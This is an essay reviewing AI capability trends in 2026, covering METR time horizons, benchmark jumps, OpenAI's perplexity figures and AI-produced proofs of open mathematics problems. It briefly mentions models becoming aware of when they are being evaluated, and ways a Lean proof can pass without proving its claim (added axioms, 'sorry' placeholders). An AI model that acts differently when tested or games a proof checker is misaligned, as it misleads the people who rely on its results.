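AI Impacts starts a new trend after two unusually large steps in a row, and o1-mini and o1 fit that rule well. The period therefore looks like a trend break that became an acceleration, much as happened with superconductors. Another acceleration may be under way. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, though the estimate covers only one company and relies heavily on METR's judgement.

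### Time horizons, and where they stop working

METR's time horizons have grown far more than the ECI in absolute terms because the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling. In the version of METR's data that Epoch used for its 2024 comparison, the horizon at a 50 percent success rate was 5 minutes for GPT-4, 39 minutes for o1, 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The largest step between record-holders after GPT-4 was a factor of 2.2, from a GPT-4 preview in November 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Those models were more than seven months apart, so the step almost exactly matches METR's original doubling time of seven months.

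In January 2026, METR published new estimates with a revised set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The horizon's estimated doubling time was now 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Part of this change came from remeasuring old models. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time between the releases of the original GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore fell from 187 days to 148, although neither model had changed. METR notes that the new doubling time is still within the old margin of error.

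The longest horizons are the least certain. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail often, and it has few of them. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 75 percent across the older tasks, and the margin of error on its horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For the strongest models, an ordinary doubling and a tenfold jump could therefore look almost the same on METR's chart.

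Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reviewed an earlier part of this record in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought that greatly expanding reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress that year, perhaps to horizons of eight hours by August, but by then GPT-5 had reached a little over two hours. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, even though companies had spent far more on training.

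His review is useful because he was looking for a jump he considered plausible, and it didn't happen. By METR's estimates, horizons still passed eight hours about six months later, after several more releases. Someone waiting for a single model to make the jump would have been disappointed in August 2025 and might then have underestimated how far AI would get by February.

### When one test leaps

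Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are the clearest example of a sudden gain. The test consists of game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI model scored 0.50 percent in March 2026. Less than six months later, it reported a score of 62.7 percent in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

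The same models' scores differed much less on the ECI. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, using a slightly later version of the index than it used for the other two scores in the table.

| Model | Released | ECI | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 62.7% |

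Extending Epoch's straight-line trend to the day Astra began rolling out gives 165.3, so Astra was about six weeks ahead of the trend. Astra's score is well within Epoch's range of 162 to 171 for the next record-holder.

One reason for the contrast is that the S-shaped curve Epoch AI fits to each benchmark is much steeper for some tests than for others. In its simplest form, the curve gives a model with an index value E an expected score S of

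$$S = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(E-D)}}$$

D is the index value at which a model scores 50 percent, and k sets how steep the curve is. The table compares two imaginary tests that both have a D of 165.

| ECI | Steep test (k = 0.5) | Gradual test (k = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | 0.7% | 18% |
| 160 | 8% | 32% |
| 165 | 50% | 50% |
| 170 | 92% | 68% |

At 14 points a year, the rows are a little over four months apart. Both columns show the same models improving at the same rate, but on the steep test AI goes from very poor to excellent in about a year, while on the gradual one it makes respectable progress.

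Scores on a test probably rise steeply when most of its questions depend on the same skill. A model that can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by experimenting will fail nearly every environment in ARC-AGI-3, but once it can, many of them become solvable at about the same time. Scores rise more gradually on a test that mixes easy and hard questions from many fields.

The real scores roughly fit this explanation. A curve drawn through Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, with k close to 0.5, predicts a score of 11 percent for Claude Opus 5. The model scored 30 percent, which the curve predicts for a model with an ECI 2.6 points higher, or about two months later. Three models are far too few to establish the shape of a curve, but they show that a rise of 62 percentage points doesn't require a jump in general ability.

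The software around the model, called a scaffold, affected the score too. On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation also ran GPT-6 Astra with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long game. The same model scored 99.9 percent, 37 points higher than with the standard scaffold. That gain was larger than the difference between Claude Opus 5 and Astra on the standard scaffold. Testing only with the standard scaffold would have missed a capability overhang, meaning ability the model already had but the test didn't show.

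The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is a threshold effect, and it may be important for anyone who needs a system that can navigate unfamiliar software. The test had existed for less than six months, too short a time to establish a trend that the rise could have broken. Developers could also have trained their systems for similar games since the test's release. Scores on the hardest problems in Epoch's FrontierMath show a similar pattern over a longer period.

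### What an average can hide

A better candidate for a trend break is GPT-6 Astra's performance when it can't write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (CoT stands for chain of thought) measures 50 percent time horizons for models that have to answer at once. Based on models from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimate that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute independently estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

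If 30 minutes is right, Astra arrived about three years ahead of the forecast, a far larger jump than anything on the ECI since 2022. The estimate is rough because Astra gets nearly everything in the test right, and the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Even at 8 minutes, Astra would be more than a year early. The gains were clearest on puzzles that need many steps in sequence, which models have usually had to write down. OpenAI may have found a way to fit more such steps into the network itself, but the test can't show whether it did.

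An ability can thus jump by years' worth of progress while the ECI stays within weeks of its trend. The ECI is more complicated than an average, but a plain average shows why. Suppose an index is the plain average of scores in 41 skills, and AI suddenly gains 40 points in one of them, almost three years' progress. The index rises by about one point, less than a month's progress, which is too little to distinguish from the normal variation between releases.

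Averaging scores across skills is a reasonable way to measure general ability, since a large gain in one skill out of 41 is a small change overall. It misleads when one skill holds back all the others, as short range once limited the usefulness of aeroplanes. An AI might write good code, read the literature and know enough to do original research, and still be unable to work alone because it doesn't notice when a project has gone wrong. Fixing that fault would matter more than a year of gains on ordinary tests.

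The index could also miss a general jump if a model saturated every available test. In one edition of the ECI, Epoch gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3, with an error range of 158.4 to 170.3. The top of that range is more than seven months of progress above the score. People would have to write harder tests before they could measure how large the jump was.

The index is far less likely to have missed years of progress in everything at once than a jump in a specific ability that few benchmarks cover, such as working without supervision for a week. For most of the period, the best models still failed some tests, and rival companies kept producing models with similar scores. But a model could acquire the last skill it needs for independent research while its ECI rises by the usual point or so a month.

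## Do OpenAI's perplexity figures show that new abilities arrive suddenly?

The ECI rates finished models on tests that people write, so it can miss an ability nobody thought to test. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text straight after pretraining, before they are finished. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks new abilities appear as prediction error falls, and that this could suddenly change AI research as soon as 2027.

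The figures show that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than in the years before. They are weak evidence that abilities arrive suddenly, because Pachocki matched abilities to perplexity values after seeing both. OpenAI's models also gained many abilities during almost three years in which the error hardly changed.

### What OpenAI measured

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. A program that predicts a text well only has to store the places where its guesses are wrong, so better prediction is equivalent to better compression. OpenAI has tracked its models' prediction error for years, and Pachocki published the measurements from GPT-3.5 onward.

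Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which was not in the models' training data. Pachocki chose code because OpenAI relies on it most today. He considers it a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki links to it |
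|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | "Transformative capabilities" in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which he can't name |

The middle column assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice. Differences of a few percentage points per token multiply over a longer text, much as success rates multiply over a long task. Over 20 tokens, perhaps a line or two of code, going from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the exact text about 100 times as probable. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 makes it about four times as probable again. That doesn't make the model four times as likely to write a working program, since there are usually many correct ways to write one.

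### From mathematics to an "avalanche" in AI research

Pachocki's case combines an observation, a causal claim and an extrapolation, each less certain than the one before. The observation is that OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki recalls that answers to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about then appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Zvi doesn't doubt this account. A count of the problems each model solved would be better evidence than a memory of whether the change was as abrupt as it felt.

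Zvi is less convinced by the causal claim that better pretraining produced the mathematical ability, because almost everything about AI improves over time and is therefore correlated. A new model may also have better reinforcement learning, more time to think or a better scaffold.

OpenAI could separate these causes by giving GPT-5.2's base model (the model after pretraining) the newest reinforcement learning, and giving the newest base model the older kind. If only the newest base model solved open problems, and did so with either kind of reinforcement learning, Pachocki would have a strong case. If the old base model also solved many after the newest reinforcement learning, that training would explain much of the ability. The ability may well need both, if better pretraining made success just common enough for reinforcement learning to work.

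Pachocki extrapolates from mathematics to deep learning, the field that builds these models. He writes that "as soon as 2027 we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining. He grants that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but argues that its researchers have often missed simple insights for years. Chain-of-thought prompting supports this argument, since it needed no new hardware and people could have tried it earlier.

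A mathematical idea is finished once someone has checked the proof, but a pretraining idea has to work in a real training run, and one that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. An AI equally good at both subjects could therefore still make slower progress in deep learning. Pachocki's use of "as soon as" and "conceivably" also presents 2027 as an early possibility rather than the expected date.

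If AI's research ability did jump suddenly, progress could then accelerate. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom Zvi quotes, says that clever ideas lower the error, a lower error means a better model, and better models produce more clever ideas.

### Abilities that grew while the error stood still

Pachocki's own graph contains the fact that is hardest to reconcile with his account. Zvi reads the graph as showing that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. He concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

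AI changed a great deal in those years, as METR's time horizons show, but the prediction error alone would not have revealed this. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, four weeks after GPT-5.1 had scored 17.6 percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. Willison also concluded from GPT-5.2 and one other model that coding had crossed an invisible line.

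Two models can predict text about equally well and still have very different abilities. Zvi reads the text-prediction errors of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 as similar, but GPT-5.5 came out more than a year later and benefited from what OpenAI had learned about reasoning in between.

Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining among the limits of his measure. He also thinks GPT-4 could already use written-out reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to develop the reasoning models. On this view, OpenAI spent the flat years using up a capability overhang that GPT-4 had created. This is plausible and fits what Bob McGrew has said about how reasoning models developed.

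It also makes the theory very hard to refute. An ability that appears after the error falls can be attributed to pretraining, and so can one that appears while the error is flat, on the grounds that pretraining had created it earlier and someone has now drawn it out. Testing the theory would require measuring how much hidden ability a model has before anyone draws it out, and nobody knows how to do that.

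### Why every ability seems to have a threshold

Pachocki's record includes only 13 models since GPT-3.5, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Each model has one perplexity value, so the value for the first model to do something well will look like a threshold for that ability, even if the ability grew gradually. Release dates would give thresholds in the same way, such as 2022 for fluent conversation and 2026 for solving open mathematics problems, but the dates didn't cause those abilities.

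Some of the abilities appeared in weaker models. Chain-of-thought prompting was improving scores on word problems in 2022, before GPT-4 came out. Pachocki says GPT-4 was "proficient" at it, which doesn't mean GPT-4 was the first model capable of it.

Cybersecurity ability also seems to have grown gradually. GPT-5.6 Sol's base model has an error of roughly 0.82, slightly short of the range where Pachocki places the transformative abilities. According to Zvi's *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI said at launch that Sol was a "step function better" than GPT-5.5 and a meaningful step up in cybersecurity, though not at the highest level of its risk framework. This is a company's description of its own flagship, not a measurement, but it suggests that the ability was growing before the error reached 0.8.

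None of this rules out real thresholds. Du and colleagues found some in smaller models, and they tested enough models to have many values on either side of each threshold. OpenAI's record has few models on either side of 0.8, and those models differ in many ways besides their prediction error.

Zvi reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the graph by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on it. Pachocki says nearly the same, writing that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these values. Pachocki sees the pattern as a reason to watch the number closely, while Yudkowsky sees it as support for his old complaint that you can't tell from a smooth curve what will happen along it.

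### The bend in 2026

Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the prediction error itself, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the calculation. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence against the view that pretraining had stopped improving models.

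This could be a lasting acceleration or a one-time recovery. The forum user gw argues for a recovery in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, long enough for another very large training run. OpenAI might have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and used computing power it already had. The argument relies partly on industry reports and guesswork, and gw calls it only the hypothesis to beat.

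The older figures give this some support. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4 a year later. At that rate, OpenAI would have reached 0.76 in early 2025. Two models are a poor basis for a trend, but on this comparison the fast progress of 2026 still hadn't made up for the slow years. AI Impacts would not count such a recovery as a discontinuity.

Pachocki mostly agrees with gw about the cause. He attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

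The cause affects when OpenAI will reach the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities. The table shows projections from 0.76 in November 2026 at three rates.

| Fall in log-perplexity per year | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (2022 to early 2026) | August 2029 | July 2030 |
| 0.05 (average from GPT-3.5 to November 2026) | February 2028 | June 2028 |
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | April 2027 | May 2027 |

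OpenAI would reach that point well within the one-to-two-year window on the recent trend, near the end of the window on the long-run average, and at least eight months after it at the old rate. OpenAI may already be closer than the table assumes, since Zvi sees a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. But a base model needs months of further training and testing before anyone outside the company can use it.

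The size of the step from 0.76 to 0.69 is also uncertain, because nobody knows the lowest achievable error. If L is the log-perplexity and F is that floor, the share of the avoidable error that a step removes is

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{old}} - F}$$

Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 15 percent of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.3, and 44 percent if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If he is right, the curve could flatten just as the abilities became more impressive, so a slowdown on the graph would not rule out a jump.

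### Could the curve be misleading?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but thinks it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of text.

One possible distortion comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950. If both models have a log-perplexity of 0.91, the first has a total error of 910 on the file and the second about 865. The second model is 5 percent better, but the graph shows no change. Developers can avoid this by measuring bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the file:

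$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{log-perplexity} \times \text{number of tokens}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

Such a correction could reveal some progress in the flat years, which would make the bend less sharp. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

The choice of text is a more serious worry. Code from one company repeats the same function names, coding habits and internal tools. If OpenAI trained its newer models on more such code, their error on the snapshot could fall without a matching gain in general ability, even if they had never seen the snapshot. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports a similar effect on ordinary benchmarks, where models score better when a test's words resemble those in their pretraining data.

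Perplexity figures for a wider range of text would help answer this question. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) points out that a single body of text mixes many kinds of language, and it measures how well a model predicts each of 546 kinds. If OpenAI's models had improved as sharply on medical papers, novels and other companies' code, few people would suspect an artefact.

Microsoft has provided a partial check. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, in a statement that Zvi reproduces. The company used OpenAI's test text, with permission, and the same tokenizer, so the result is directly comparable with OpenAI's. Suleyman said the model was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

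Microsoft trained MAI-2 Base for 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips, and the model uses 80 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). If low scores required training on OpenAI's private code, an outside company should have done much worse. However, Microsoft is not a complete outsider, because it has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. One result near 0.82 also doesn't show whether the later fall to 0.76 reflects general ability.

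Comparisons with other companies will be harder, since they use different tokenizers and don't have OpenAI's test text. Suleyman suggests switching to bits per byte and new shared tests. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* already reports bits per byte for code, question answering, science and mathematics.

Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to the news site PYMNTS, which doesn't name them. The objection is sound, because if an engineer at OpenAI once wrote a line with a bug in it, a model lowers its error by predicting the bug. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that the measure can't be used to predict how an agent will behave once it has access to real systems. Both objections are reasons not to judge a model's reliability or safety by log-perplexity, and so not to use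 it alone to predict when people can stop checking an AI's work. They do less to weaken Pachocki's claim about hidden abilities, because he also lists the measure's distance from real tasks as one of its limits.

### What a prediction in advance would have to say

OpenAI expected large gains before they came. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the GPT-4.5 team already believed small improvements in pretraining could change a model's behaviour disproportionately. Brockman spoke of a "line of sight to much better models coming this year" in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. These statements show some foresight, but neither specified an ability or the perplexity at which it would appear.

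Pachocki forecasts new abilities at values between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't name them, and he says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. The forecast can hardly fail, because AI will almost certainly be able to do something new and important by the time a model reaches 0.69, even if that has nothing to do with the number.

A useful prediction would specify the ability, the test and the score before the model exists. The later training and the computing power spent on each problem would also have to stay about the same, or nobody could tell which change had mattered. And the prediction would have to differ from what steady improvement would produce.

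Suppose OpenAI kept a secret set of 100 open problems in deep learning, and its models solved 2 of them at a log-perplexity of 0.82, 4 at 0.79 and 8 at 0.76. The number solved doubles with every fall of 0.03, so the same trend would give about 40 at 0.69. That increase would feel sudden to the people reading the answers, even though it followed the existing trend. Someone who believes in a threshold at 0.70 would need to predict a sharper jump, such as from 8 solved problems at 0.71 to 80 at 0.69.

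OpenAI could save copies of one model during pretraining, rather than wait for a new model at each of those values. It could then give each copy the same further training and see whether the scores rise gradually or all at once. It would need several copies near each value, because Wen and colleagues found that copies saved close together can behave very differently. It would also need to hide the purpose of the test, since Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them.

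MAI-2 Base is a cheaper test. In October 2026, Microsoft was still training it further after pretraining. If prediction error largely determines how capable a model can become, the finished version should roughly match GPT-5.6 Sol in mathematics and cybersecurity. If it falls far short, Pachocki could still say that Microsoft had failed to bring out the model's abilities, unless he says beforehand how much further training would be enough.

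## Did AI become an independent researcher in mathematics and science in 2026?

Pachocki's example of an avalanche came from mathematics, which is also the best available test of whether AI has become an independent researcher. Computers can check proofs, and the most famous open problems are older than language models, so nobody chose them to make AI look good. In 2026, AI systems found correct new proofs of great importance. How independently they worked is less clear, because people chose the problems and sometimes the approach, and AI companies have disclosed little about the rest. There is much less evidence of independent work in the laboratory sciences.

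### From solved problems to open ones

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. According to systems-analysis.ru, mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark and know the solutions, and a program can check the final answers to most of the problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

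The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch published a corrected version of Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026, fixing errors that had affected 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the 5 percent score of the best model of July 2025 would have been about 9 percent on the sound problems. The corrections therefore explain very little of the rise. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, OpenAI funded the creation of these problems, which is one reason to give more weight to results on problems that nobody had solved.

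*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of that kind, which Epoch AI ran on 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from 652 unsolved ones as the most significant and difficult. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had an offline library of papers but no internet access, and they had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, in 15 and 16 hours. The other four models solved none.

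Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which raised the number of solved problems to five. Astra solved one of the five in all six attempts and another in all four, but all 172 attempts at the other problems failed. As in METR's repeated runs, trying again mostly gave the same result. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 each. Nearly all of the money went to failed attempts, since no successful attempt cost more than $1,384.

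The same model solved nearly all of Tier 4 but only 3 percent of the Erdős problems. Every Tier 4 problem has a solution its writer already knows, while an open problem may be beyond every known method. A Tier 4 problem also usually needs only the right final answer, but a proof needs every step to hold, and errors compound. Lean makes the task even harder. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. Astra may have failed on some problems because it couldn't translate a good idea into Lean for $300.

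The low score was soon out of date. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a large OpenAI release that month. Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch's 17 include any solutions by people, and OpenAI had no $300 limit per problem.

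In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions online that others had overlooked, according to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025). The unit distance result, which came six months later, held up, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) treats it as historically significant. In August, OpenAI published Astra's results on ten more open problems. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find them would have cost about $2,000.

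### What a Lean check establishes

The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code does what it should, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The user writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms or results already verified. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, so an AI can try thousands of flawed arguments without anyone having to read them.

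A file can still pass without proving what its title promises, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains how:

- The file may add axioms. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, rests on three standard ones. An author who adds the difficult part of the argument as a fourth has assumed it instead of proving it.
- The proof may contain a placeholder. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and everything built on the gap then goes through.
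- The statement may be wrong. The kernel checks the theorem as the code states it, and a person has to judge whether that is the theorem mathematicians care about.

Software can find extra axioms and placeholders in a proof in seconds. It is harder to catch a formal statement that doesn't match the intended problem, and the error can come from the original source. In November 2025, Harmonic announced that its AI model Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 in six hours, and a proof checker confirmed the proof. But Spektrum reports that the problem existed in two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had left out an important condition in two of his three papers on the problem. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result.

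The kernel could also have bugs. Epoch assumes Lean has some but expects them to let a false proof through only very rarely, and several independently written checkers reduce the risk further. Even a perfect check can't show whether a proof is new, who had the idea, or why the theorem is true. Much of the argument over the mathematics of 2026 concerned those questions.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

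The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

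On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had found such a breakdown. In its example, a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest moving. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis, and its centre shrinks as it speeds up. The Brighter Side's *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* notes that the official rules allow such a force.

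OpenAI chose the problem after hearing rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It assigned its agents to all the open ones and a few other problems, according to a company statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean. The effort used about 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. OpenAI announced a solution to only one of the Millennium problems it had tried.

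How much the agents found by themselves is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says that OpenAI's approach was similar to theirs and that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. He also says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and got no answer. OpenAI says it did not access their user data, and its researcher Sebastien Bubeck called the allegations false, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*.

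Knowing that a problem is solvable is useful, but knowing which approach works is far more useful. OpenAI's decision to try all the open Millennium problems suggests that it didn't know exactly where to look. But only the prompts and training data could show whether the agents had help with the approach.

The proof's correctness is much less controversial. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though the article also said "if the result holds up". The Clay Institute has not recognised the proof as a solution, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

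On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown without any outside force (f = 0). This result is stronger but, for now, less well established. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released, and nobody outside the team had reported confirming the proof.

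### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October with its next announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), and grouped them into 372 families of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company chose roughly 4,000 problems itself, gave them to an unreleased model and published the results it thought significant enough. If each family answered one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9 percent of the problems. The true rate could be higher, because some families cover several problems and OpenAI left out minor results.

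People seem to have guided this work very little. OpenAI told Scientific American that one agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports exceptions, including a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose paper people also edited to make it easier to read.

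If OpenAI's account is right, the October release is better evidence of independence than the Navier–Stokes proof, and each result cost a tiny fraction as much. But the company did not publish the prompts, and a single prompt could be one sentence or three pages of hints. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat the claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

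Many of the proofs come with a Lean version, but OpenAI accepts that some of the others may contain errors. An advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI said the release includes solutions to hundreds of open questions, but did not endorse them. Specialists have closely studied some of the main results, including one often called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros of the zeta function with real part greater than 7/8. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford called it a "colossal shock" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. He said the proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together.

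### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which connects the whole numbers with the primes. For complex numbers s with a real part greater than 1, it is

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

and mathematicians extend it to all other complex numbers except 1. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of the function has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Among the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes and misses by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). A proof guarantees that the error stays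 small for numbers too large for anyone to check.

Alpöge chose this problem himself and had planned for it since he was a student. By his account, he steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, in a setting he already understood, and Claude then supplied decisive steps. One was a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge expects that step to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports him saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics it used.

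The account of who did what comes only from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He made his announcement the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He admitted that the timing was horrible but denied any cynical motive. It would also be odd for him to invent an account in which he doesn't understand his own most famous result.

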